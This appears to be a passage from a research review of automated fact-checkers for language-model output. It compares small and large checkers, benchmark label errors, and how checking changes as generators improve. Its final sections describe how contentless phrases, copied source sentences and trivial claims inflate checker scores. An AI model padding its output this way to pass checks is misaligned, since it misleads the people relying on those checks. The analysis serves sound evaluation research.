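The small checker was weak on claims that take several steps to verify. The table gives each model's macro-F1 on each part of ClearFacts. The models include ClearCheck, the eight-billion-parameter checker that Seo and colleagues trained on chains of linked facts.

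| Part of ClearFacts | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck 8B | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 86.7 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| SciFact | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| HoVer | 76.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 60.0 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| All | 81.2 | 83.8 | 88.7 |

Training on linked facts narrowed the gap on HoVer from 11 points to under 4. On CoverBench, ClearCheck was still more than ten points behind o1, and MiniCheck was not far above chance.

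### Newer checkers against newer models

FaithLens, the eight-billion-parameter checker that learned to explain its verdicts, has the strongest published result for a small model. Si and colleagues tested it on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer, and these are the macro-F1 scores:

| Dataset | MiniCheck 7B | FaithLens 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 70.0 | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 72.7 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
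| TofuEval-MediaSum | 74.3 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 77.8 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| WiCE | 85.9 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| REVEAL | 91.0 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| ClaimVerify | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 86.8 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| ExpertQA | 72.9 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| LFQA | 89.0 | 92.1 | 89.9 |
| RAGTruth | 86.9 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| HoVer | 74.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| **Average** | **80.7** | **86.4** | **86.1** |

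FaithLens beat OpenAI's o3 (average 82.1) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think (84.4), which wrote the explanations used to train FaithLens. Checking about 1,200 examples cost $0.1 with FaithLens and $15.3 with GPT-5.2.

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied. FaithLens's average is 0.3 points higher, which amounts to about four claims out of some 1,260, and the sampling error on either average is roughly two points in each direction. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven datasets and FaithLens on four, and FaithLens's higher average comes mainly from MeetingBank and XSum. FaithLens leads MiniCheck by much too large a margin to be chance, and its scores varied less across datasets than those of any other model in the study.

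The FaithLens paper reports using the test data cleaned by Seo and colleagues, but its scores look like the ones from before the cleaning. On HoVer, it reports 79.9 for o1 and 73.6 for GPT-4o. Seo and colleagues reported 79.5 and 73.2 before cleaning, and 84.6 and 78.2 after. Different prompts could explain this, but MiniCheck, a trained checker, shows the same pattern. It averages about 81 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets in the FaithLens paper, compared with 81.6 before cleaning and 86.7 after in the earlier paper. FaithLens's tests therefore probably still used the original labels, at least in part, and those labels favoured small checkers.

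Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Over the same 12 datasets, o1 averages 76.8 in the FaithLens paper, but in Seo and colleagues' per-dataset results it averages about 84.5 without examples in the prompt and 90.3 with them. This range is far larger than any difference between FaithLens and GPT-5.2, so I would not conclude from the table that a small checker has overtaken well-prompted large models.

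Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, got a result closer to what the few-shot scores suggest. On six of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, GPT-5 scored 85.9, their own eight-billion-parameter checker 83.7 and MiniCheck 81.4. The study shares authors with the FaithLens paper and reports the same MiniCheck scores, so it isn't an independent test. It does show that the starting model matters. Trained on the same data, the checker built from Qwen3-8B scored 83.7 and the one built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5.

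Their checker lists its evidence, names the type of error and writes a correction, which is expensive. Running it on 519 examples cost $4.4, compared with $23.9 for GPT-5. At about 0.8 cents per example, it cost roughly a hundred times as much as FaithLens, which is the same size. Large models also differ in price. In the FaithLens comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think cost $1.2, 12 times as much as FaithLens, while GPT-5.2 cost about 150 times as much. The 400-fold cost difference from 2024 therefore doesn't apply to every pair of models.

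Two other results from 2026 suggest that the task matters as much as the model. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, tested the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck on 120 responses from RAGTruth. Its AUC was 0.950 on question answering, but 0.708 and 0.723 on the corpus's other two tasks. The assistant uses MiniCheck only for question answering. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested general models as agents that looked up court opinions and searched legal texts for false citations. The stronger models, such as GPT-5, found more than 80 percent of the misquotations and misrepresented opinions, and the weaker ones found about half. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per case and Qwen3-8B averaged 7.5. None of these agents was a trained entailment checker, but size may well matter more when the model has to find the evidence itself.

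The newest large model in the direct comparisons is GPT-5.2, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Claims that models miss and claims that people dispute

In the 68 cases where Seo and colleagues found a large model at fault, the most common mistake was overlooking a detail of the claim (47 percent), followed by misreading the evidence (37 percent). The rest were over-generalisations and arithmetic errors. Their examples come from GPT-4o and o3-mini, so even large models make these mistakes.

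One claim stated that the co-founder of ByKolles Racing, the youngest son of Romulus Kolles, had run the Spyker Formula One team, which later became Force India. GPT-4o confirmed the links between these people and teams one by one and accepted the claim, but it overlooked the word "youngest", which the document did not support.

In a malaria trial, 5 of 14 vaccinated volunteers and all 6 volunteers on a placebo became infected. One claim correctly put the difference in infection rates at 0.643 (1 − 5/14). GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated volunteers instead of 14, got 0.615 and rejected the claim.

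Other mistakes involved a single word. A council transcript recorded that a "motion carries", and o3-mini wrongly accepted the claim that the vote was unanimous. In a story about a photographer creeping up on a lion, "the hunter" meant the lion. According to a summary, the camera's click alerted the lion "to the hunter's presence", and o3-mini took the hunter to be the photographer.

The disputed claims in GrayFacts are different, because a careful reader could defend either verdict:

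- **Vague wording.** A bookmaker deleted a tweet, and its spokesperson called it a joke and added that "no offense was meant". The claim was that the company had apologised.
- **Background knowledge.** A football report referred to "United", and the claim to the "Red Devils". A reader has to know that both names mean Manchester United.
- **Missing context.** An article discussed a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the claim named Terry Richardson.
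- **Rounding.** A document gave the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the claim said "around 198".

Missing context accounts for 38 percent of GrayFacts, wording for 30, background knowledge for 20 and numbers for 10. MiniCheck accepted 59 percent of the claims that depend on background knowledge, slightly more than its rate for the whole set. General strictness therefore explains its verdicts better than the fact that small checkers have learned fewer facts.

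Bai and colleagues tested error types more systematically by planting errors in claims and asking models to detect them and name their type. When a claim reversed the order of two events or of cause and effect, GPT-5 named the right type 17 percent of the time and the team's own checker 89 percent. But the checker had been trained on errors generated the same way. On FRANK, a dataset of real errors labelled by people, the two were almost level, at 77.2 and 76.5. Scores on planted errors can therefore greatly overstate a small checker's accuracy.

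### What an average can show when annotators disagree

Random label errors do less harm than one might think. If a checker is right with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong independently of the checker's mistakes, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 6.7 percent of labels are wrong, the rate Seo and colleagues found, and the errors fall at random, a checker that is 95 percent accurate scores about 89.0 percent and one that is 85 percent accurate scores about 80.3 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.7, but the order stays the same. For wrong labels to reverse a ranking, as they did with MiniCheck and o1, they have to match one model's answers more often than the other's.

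The labels that Seo and colleagues corrected were mostly too strict, but labels in other datasets can be too lenient. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. Where both models opposed the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71 percent of cases on QAGS-C and 87 percent on SummEval. The SummEval cases included 34 summaries in which both models had found an error and the original annotators had not, and the reviewers judged that the annotators had been too lenient in all 34.

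The reviewers could see the models' explanations, and a fluent explanation can persuade someone who would otherwise have agreed with the label. A better test would have shown some reviewers equally fluent arguments for the opposite verdict. Even though the two reviewers saw the same explanations, they agreed with each other on only 88 percent of the disputed QAGS-C summaries and 83 percent of the SummEval ones.

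An average over such data can still establish large differences. FaithLens is better than AlignScore, which scored 75.6 in the same test, and no plausible amount of label noise would change that. But the average can't show which of two models is better when they are a point or two apart, because the choice of prompt, the treatment of ambiguous claims and the strictness of the annotators each move scores by more. On disputed claims, a high score mostly means that the checker applies the same standard as the annotators. A developer who wants a different standard should treat disagreements over those claims as differences in policy and score the claims separately.

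An average also doesn't give the rate of false acceptances on the text a particular system produces. To estimate that rate, a developer needs enough claims from that system that people have labelled as unsupported. If a checker wrongly accepts 20 of 100 such claims, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. At the same rate, it would be about 17 points for the 21 unsupported claims that remained in AggreFact-CNN after cleaning.

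## Does checking get harder as the generator improves?

A better generator should make fewer errors, so fewer should get past the same checker. But the errors that remain may be subtler, in which case the checker would catch a smaller share of them.

### Fewer errors, more false alarms

Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and passes 80 percent of supported ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 claims from each of two generators, one with 20 percent of its claims unsupported and the other with 2 percent.

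| | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Supported claims flagged | 160 | 196 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | **50%** | **7.5%** |
| Unsupported claims passed | 40 | 4 |
| Supported claims passed | 640 | 784 |
| **Error rate of passed text** | **5.9%** | **0.5%** |

If r is the share of claims that are wrong, s the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and q the share of supported claims that it passes, then:

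Share of alarms that are right = sr / [sr + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

Error rate of passed text = (1 − s)r / [(1 − s)r + q(1 − r)]

Balanced accuracy is 80 percent in both columns, so a benchmark score would hide the change.

The better generator's lower error rate helps filtering, but a larger share of what the filter removes is now sound. If the pipeline deletes every flagged claim, the text loses about a fifth of its content, with 12 supported claims removed for each unsupported one. With the weaker generator, the ratio was one to one.

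Human review is affected more, because a reviewer has to read about 13 alarms, up from two, to find one error, and may well start to dismiss them. For half of the alarms to be right at the lower error rate, the checker would have to cut the share of supported claims it flags from 20 percent to 1.6 percent while still catching the same share of errors.

The same score also means something different when the generator improves. Evidence that made an error 50 percent likely with the weaker generator makes it only 7.5 percent likely with the stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses systems that can send an answer to a second, more resource-intensive check. The best policy is to accept high scores, reject low ones and send the rest to the second check. This holds only if the first check's scores are calibrated, so that the second check would accept 70 percent of the answers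 that score 0.7, for example. A new generator can make the scores miscalibrated, so a developer should reset both cutoffs whenever the generator changes.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, feed a finished response to a separate language model and train a simple classifier on that model's internal activations. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the classifier's F1 for unsupported responses was 0.76 on the RAGTruth test set, where 35 percent of responses contain unsupported content. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10 percent do, F1 was 0.40. If the classifier had caught the same share of unsupported responses and passed the same share of supported ones as before, its F1 would still have dropped to roughly 0.5, so the lower rate of unsupported responses probably explains most of the fall.

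### How often leading models are unfaithful now

Published error rates for leading models look much higher than 2 percent. Vectara relaunched its leaderboard shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, using more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Its checker, HHEM, flagged 13.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries and more than 10 percent of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest rate was 3.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter model from an earlier generation. A May 2026 copy of the leaderboard in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. The range of 6.5 to 19.2 percent that Hobbs and Hinson cite for October 2026 comes from the same leaderboard.

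Judges built on large models also find many failures. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark, includes a test of answers based on supplied documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that the first version of that test combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 percent for accuracy, GPT-5 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on the benchmark but was five points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test, so a more capable model is not always more faithful.

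Vectara's rates are per summary, whereas the calculation above is per claim. If a summary makes ten claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the summary has a 9.6 percent chance of containing an error. For a checker that works claim by claim, the generator's error rate may therefore already be as low as 2 percent.

The checker's mistakes can also account for most of a published hallucination rate. Suppose only 2 percent of a model's summaries contain an error, and HHEM catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the faithful summaries. The leaderboard would then show a rate of 6.5 percent, and about three quarters of the flagged summaries would be false alarms. As generators improve, the published rate depends increasingly on the checker's false alarms.

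These mistakes can also affect rankings. Vectara's researchers compared the leaderboard's order of ten models with an order based on human annotations and found 16 of the 45 pairs reversed. The annotations covered only articles selected for their difficulty, so the leaderboard may rank models more accurately on ordinary ones.

### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

Suppose the better generator's errors are subtler, and the checker catches only 40 percent of them instead of 80. Filtering then lowers the error rate only slightly, from 2 percent in the unfiltered text to 1.5 percent in the text that passes. Readers still see fewer errors than they did with the weaker generator.

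Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, used nine datasets of annotated news summaries to test whether error detectors are less accurate on summaries from newer models. They sorted the summaries into three groups by the model that wrote them: models that predate the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the leading summarisers of the time, such as BART and T5. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four detectors on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. One detector, QAFactEval, generates questions about a summary and compares the answers with those in the source.

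| Detector | Oldest models | Early Transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC, histogram version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, direct verdict | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

All nine detectors in the study did worse on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest, and the five trained detectors lost about ten points of balanced accuracy on average. The researchers attribute the drop to the oldest summarisers making obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves. The newer models' lower error rate can't explain it, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the error rate. Outdated thresholds can't explain it either, since the researchers set a separate threshold for each group.

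Scores did not drop this way on XSum, where each summary is a single sentence. The histogram version of SummaC scored 67.5 on summaries from the oldest models and 67.0 on those from the newest, while QAFactEval improved from 60.5 to 65.9. This may be because the errors changed less. About 70 percent of them added material from outside the article, whether the model was old or new.

RAGTruth allows a closer comparison, because all six of its generators responded to the same prompts. Rathmayr and colleagues tested LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter model that marks unsupported words. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.89 on responses from four open models, but 0.77 on GPT-4's responses and 0.73 on GPT-3.5's. AUC doesn't depend on the error rate, so the two OpenAI models' errors seem to have been harder to detect. The evidence is thin, though, because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained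 an error and all six generators date from 2023. Also, among the three Llama 2 models, the largest was no harder to check than the smallest.

A benchmark that mixes generators can make checking look easier than it is. LettuceDetect's AUC was 0.864 on the pooled responses, but averaged 0.826 when the researchers scored each generator's responses separately. In a mixed pool, a detector can score higher by detecting the style of a model that makes many errors, even if it can't separate that model's wrong responses from its correct ones.

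Some errors get past almost every checker. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 human-annotated summaries of 66 articles, written by ten models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The articles were chosen because five popular detectors often disagreed about their summaries. The best detector tested, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7 percent, where 50 is chance. The three original MiniCheck models scored between 50.5 and 55.0.

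The researchers selected the articles for difficulty, so these scores don't mean that modern models' errors are usually this hard to detect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how much the selection matters. MiniCheck 7B had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 percent on summaries by BART, T5 and a similar model, 79.4 on RAGTruth's summaries, and 78.8 on summaries of council meetings by language models from around 2023. On FaithBench it scored 55.7. If newer generators steadily made checking harder, the first three scores should have fallen by more than about one point.

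Even this comparison needs caution. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, because benchmarks differ in what they count as an error, how they divide the text and how they calculate the score.

Larger models did better on FaithBench, but seeing human annotations of other summaries of the same article helped more than size. OpenAI's o3-mini scored up to 68.8 without annotations and reached 84.0 when Vectara's researchers showed it those for the nine other summaries. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, reached 71.9 with the annotations, higher than any large model scored without them. Few developers will have such annotations for their own documents.

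People also find these errors hard to spot. In some batches, Bao and colleagues' annotators agreed no more often than chance until they discussed their verdicts, even though most specialized in hallucination detection. When annotators miss a subtle error, a checker that also misses it is scored as correct, so benchmarks may overstate checkers' accuracy most on text from the best generators.

### Varying the generator and the checker separately

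The clearest evidence that better generators make subtler errors comes from tasks without a grounding document. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, from two billion parameters to GPT-4o, solve problems and check one another's solutions. The problems covered mathematics (2,347), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning (901). To compare generators fairly, they measured how many wrong solutions a checker caught on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong.

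In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers similarly caught fewer mistakes by stronger generators, though they accepted a slightly larger share of the correct solutions. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to catch, whereas strong generators tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

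A larger checker didn't solve this. With strong generators, GPT-4o lost most of its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, and filtering with either one raised the accuracy of the remaining solutions by at most about ten points. A small checker was therefore nearly as useful as a large one, but only because neither helped much.

The drop from 68 to 17 percent may overstate the effect. If an answer key is wrong, a strong generator's correct solution counts as an error, even though the checker is right to accept it. The checker, Qwen2.5-72B, also comes from the same family as the stronger generator but not the weaker one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that as they get stronger, they become worse at checking their own work and better at checking other families' work. Shared family can't explain the whole pattern,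 since checkers from other families showed it too.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes at the frontier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. It compared models of similar ability, so the finding applies more to using one frontier model to check another than to using a small checker.

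### When checking takes as much inference as writing

Zhou and colleagues' checkers had no source to compare a solution with, so they often solved the problem themselves, which made checking hardly easier than generating. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39 percent of the cases where it rejected a correct one.

A checker with too little knowledge can even make selection worse. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to very hard expert questions. The answers the procedure marked as high-confidence were right only 15.2 percent of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the others. Haiku could challenge answers it could partly evaluate, but accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. When GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked, the high-confidence answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often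 than the others.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors trained on the activations of five different models all did worse on text by larger models. This may reflect a similar lack of knowledge, since the researchers suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller detector doesn't know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that judging facts from memory was easier for models than producing them only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

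A grounding document supplies knowledge that a weaker checker may lack. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested ways of detecting wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about scientists. Detectors without the scientists' profiles had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.66, while a detector with the profiles reached 0.987. This strongly supports the idea that a weaker model can check grounded text. But looking up facts in a profile is easy, and three things can make checking against a document much harder.

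When the source is long, a checker can accept a claim once it finds enough support, but to reject the claim it has to rule out support anywhere in the document. A checker that reads one chunk at a time can't settle claims that depend on the whole document, such as "the council never discussed the budget" or "cost was the main objection". The generator can also read the document once and write ten claims, while the checker may have to search the document again for each claim.

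There is little human-labelled evidence on long documents. The middle half of the passages behind FaithBench were 106 to 380 words long. Vectara's measured hallucination rates rise with the length and complexity of the article, but some of that increase could come from false alarms by HHEM.

**Expert material.** One text in Vectara's collection is a manual for a chip whose start-up depends on 16 pins. Pins 8 and 9 select the type of Ethernet connection if the chip starts over a network, and pin 10 matters only in certain other modes. Suppose a summary says that pin 10 selects the connection type. The claim uses the manual's own terms, so to reject it a checker has to work out which pins apply in which mode, much as the writer had to. People also struggle with specialist language. In a pilot for FaithBench, annotators had trouble with European sports terms, and the researchers removed passages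 that caused such problems, so the benchmark may understate the difficulty of expert text.

A claim that combines several passages is harder to check than one that rests on a single passage. If a claim rests on four passages and a checker reads each correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it reads all four correctly only 66 percent of the time. Shared words also help the checker less when the generator puts the combined result in its own terms. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that every checker they tested was less accurate when such surface cues pointed to the wrong verdict.

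Large models also do worse on expert claims and synthesis. In Si and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 had a macro-F1 of 92.2 on steps in a model's reasoning, but 79.6 on answers to experts' questions and 81.1 on claims that combine information from several Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's scores dropped by a similar amount. Poor labels may explain part of the drop on the experts' questions, but both tasks seem harder for checkers of any size.

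Checking and writing also seem to draw on some of the same abilities. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those that hallucinated less in their own writing tended to be better at locating errors in a given text. The correlation was imperfect, so a small model with specialised training could still check better than it writes.

Whether checking is easier than writing depends on the claim as well as on the two models. A claim that restates one sentence of the source is easy to check, however capable the generator is. If the source only implies the claim, the checker has to make the inference itself. A generator can save the checker some searching by citing the passages behind each claim, but the checker still has to work out whether those passages together support it.

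## Can changes of wording alone alter the checker's verdict?

Changes of wording alone can alter the verdict, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of change. Paraphrasing barely changes the average score of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But adding a phrase with no content has raised the scores of several small checkers, including an earlier MiniCheck, about as much as correcting a real error does. LLM judges are less affected by such additions, but they sometimes rely on information from their training instead of the document.

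For oversight, harmless changes that raise the score are the more serious kind, because they can lead to false acceptances.

### Shared words and negation

Well before developers used NLI models to check large generators, studies found that the models relied on superficial statistical cues instead of learning how sentences relate logically. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) cites two such studies from 2018. In another study from that year, Naik and colleagues added tautologies and other phrases that left the meaning unchanged. According to *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019), these additions exploited the models' reliance on shared words, negation and sentence length.

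Thorne and Vlachos ran a similar test on systems from FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking contest. A FEVER system searches Wikipedia for evidence and decides whether that evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They wrote 65 rules for rewriting common kinds of sentence and used them to turn 2,708 claims into 29,495 new ones. One original claim was that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, which is false, since he produced it. They reworded this as the claim that there is a movie directed by D'Antoni and that it is called *Bullitt*, which keeps the meaning. They also negated it to produce the true claim that he did not direct *Bullitt*.

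Accuracy fell by 11 to 29 points on the new claims. But 42 of the 65 rewriting rules negate the claim, which changes the correct verdict as well as the wording. On rewrites that left the correct verdict unchanged, the six systems lost 8.5 to 28.3 points. Athene lost the most, falling from 68.6 to 40.3 percent, mostly because it answered "supported" regardless of the claim.

Some of these losses could come from the search for evidence, so Thorne and Vlachos also gave two NLI models the correct evidence directly. The models still lost 12 and 16 points on harmless rewrites, and between 31 and 40 points on negated claims. About 10 percent of a sample of the new claims were ungrammatical or made no sense, which is too few to explain losses of this size.

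### Cases where surface cues mislead

Ramprasad and Wallace looked for the same weakness in newer checkers. They tested six methods:

- QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the summary and its source
- the histogram version of SummaC
- UniEval, which treats checking as a yes-or-no question
- AlignScore
- an early MiniCheck built on Flan-T5, a Google model
- GPT-4o-mini, prompted as an LLM judge

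They began by training a very simple classifier to predict human labels without reading for meaning. It is a small neural network with two hidden layers, and its inputs are measurements such as the share of word pairs and names that the summary has in common with the source, the share of words that are new, and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. If the classifier gives a summary a probability p of being faithful, its confidence is the distance between p and 0.5. The researchers then sorted the test summaries into three groups:

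- **Easy:** the classifier is confident and right.
- **Medium:** its confidence is among the lowest fifth, whether it is right or wrong.
- **Hard:** it is confident and wrong.

A summary might be hard to check because it shares most of its words with the source but gets one relation wrong, or because it is faithful but uses entirely different words.

All six methods had their highest AUC on easy summaries and did much worse on hard ones. On the medium group, QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply, while UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini dropped less. A good score on a benchmark made up mostly of easy cases therefore may not show that a checker understands the text.

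Label errors could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, so the drop doesn't prove that the checkers use the same cues as the classifier. Wrong labels are more common in the hard group. Suppose 6.7 percent of labels are wrong, the rate Seo and colleagues found in their data, and the shallow classifier gives the true answer 75 percent of the time. About 18 percent of the classifier's apparent mistakes would then have wrong labels, compared with 2 percent of its apparent successes. A checker that judged these mislabeled cases correctly would be marked wrong.

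### Real corrections and harmless edits

A more direct test is to edit a summary and see how the score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness. It reordered sentences, paraphrased, simplified, shortened, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, introduced negations that kept the meaning, or added an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker should give the corrected version a higher score, and its score should hardly change after the harmless edits.

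QuestEval and SummaC scores did not change meaningfully when errors in the summaries were corrected. Most of the other methods did respond to the corrections, but UniEval and AlignScore were also very sensitive to harmless edits. Adding a source sentence to an unfaithful summary without correcting its error raised the scores of every method except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by at least as much as correcting the error did.

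MiniCheck and UniEval were also highly sensitive to negation. In one summary, a writer was mistaken about the date of a college entrance test. In the version reworded with negation, the writer did not realise the test was not on the expected day. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but rewrites of this kind often lowered the score.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the experiment with long documents and the newer, seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. They used science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers, and GPT-4o made seven kinds of edit. These are the average scores for summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights:

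| Version of the summary | MiniCheck 7B | AlignScore | SummaC, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrased | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Simplified | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Shortened | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Source sentence added | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Negated | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

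MiniCheck's average score stays within 0.01 of the original under all five kinds of rewording, while paraphrasing lowers AlignScore's by 0.14. This is good evidence that newer checkers depend less on exact wording. But increases and decreases in individual scores can cancel out in an average. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of the change for each summary, ignoring its direction, MiniCheck was among the three least stable of the six methods on the science fiction stories. They also had no human labels for the summaries, so they couldn't check whether steady scores were correct.

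Many of the negated summaries were probably wrong, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.40 may overstate MiniCheck's failure on negation. A separate NLI model flagged between 54 and 68 percent of the summaries' sentences as contradicting the originals. Negation could have confused that model itself, and the researchers argue that a sentence can look contradictory while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their own example, the original text states that the choice of model for simulating fluids depends mainly on the physical problem, and the negated version states that it does not. A checker should reject that sentence, so at least some of MiniCheck's drop is correct behaviour.

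### Additions with no content

If checkers respond to surface cues, someone could raise a summary's score by adding those cues on purpose. To find suitable phrases, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each method. They used these pairs to write an incomplete phrase that makes no claim. They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document. This sentence contains no information about the document's subject, and it is false whenever the summary is unfaithful.

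SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck all scored these phrases on their own more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries they replaced. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. The gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and smaller ones, such as Llama 7B. A leaderboard that used one of these methods could therefore rank a weaker generator above a better one because the weaker one habitually uses such a phrase.

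The effect on a single claim can be much larger than the average. In examples the researchers chose for illustration, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just under the usual threshold of 0.5. AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a summary has two claims that score 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. Adding a sentence copied from the source, which scores 0.99, lifts the average to about 0.70:

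(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.99) / 3 ≈ 0.70

The minimum is still 0.2. More generally, if n claims have a mean score of m, adding k sentences that each score s gives a new mean of:

(nm + ks) / (n + k)

For a threshold t between m and s, the new mean passes when k is greater than n(t − m) / (s − t). With the two claims above and a strict threshold of 0.8, three copied sentences are enough, although the claim that scored 0.2 is no better supported than before.

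The published scores fit this arithmetic in some cases. MiniCheck gave the incomplete phrase 0.98 and the water claim 0.005 when it scored them separately. Their average is 0.49, which matches the score of the combined text. Mujahid and colleagues also averaged sentence scores, and their legal summaries had a mean length of 4.2 sentences. To raise SummaC's average from 0.38 to 0.48, one added sentence would have to score about 0.9, which is plausible for a sentence taken from the source. MiniCheck's average fell instead, which would happen if the added sentence scored only about 0.5, perhaps because it was hard to interpret outside its original context.

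Averaging can't explain changes in the score of a checker that reads the whole text at once, because it doesn't score claims separately. If its score rises, the added words must have changed how the model judged the text, perhaps by increasing the overlap with the source or by resembling faithful examples from its training. Something similar may happen even in checkers that split the text. In the PlayStation example, AlignScore gave the added sentence 0.93 alone, and the average of 0.93 and 0.33 is 0.63, well below the 0.76 it gave the combined text. Averaging also doesn't explain why a phrase that asserts nothing scores 0.98.

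A generator can also produce padding, even when the checker makes no mistakes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied FActScore in *CORE*. FActScore splits a biography into small claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Biographies by Mistral 7B normally scored 54 percent. After the researchers trained the model on a few hand-written examples and its own imitations of them, it scored 83 percent when it wrote obvious facts and 78 percent when it repeated the same easy facts. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82 percent by writing trivial claims. The claims may well be true, but a generator can raise its score by telling the reader less.

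### LLM judges and their own knowledge

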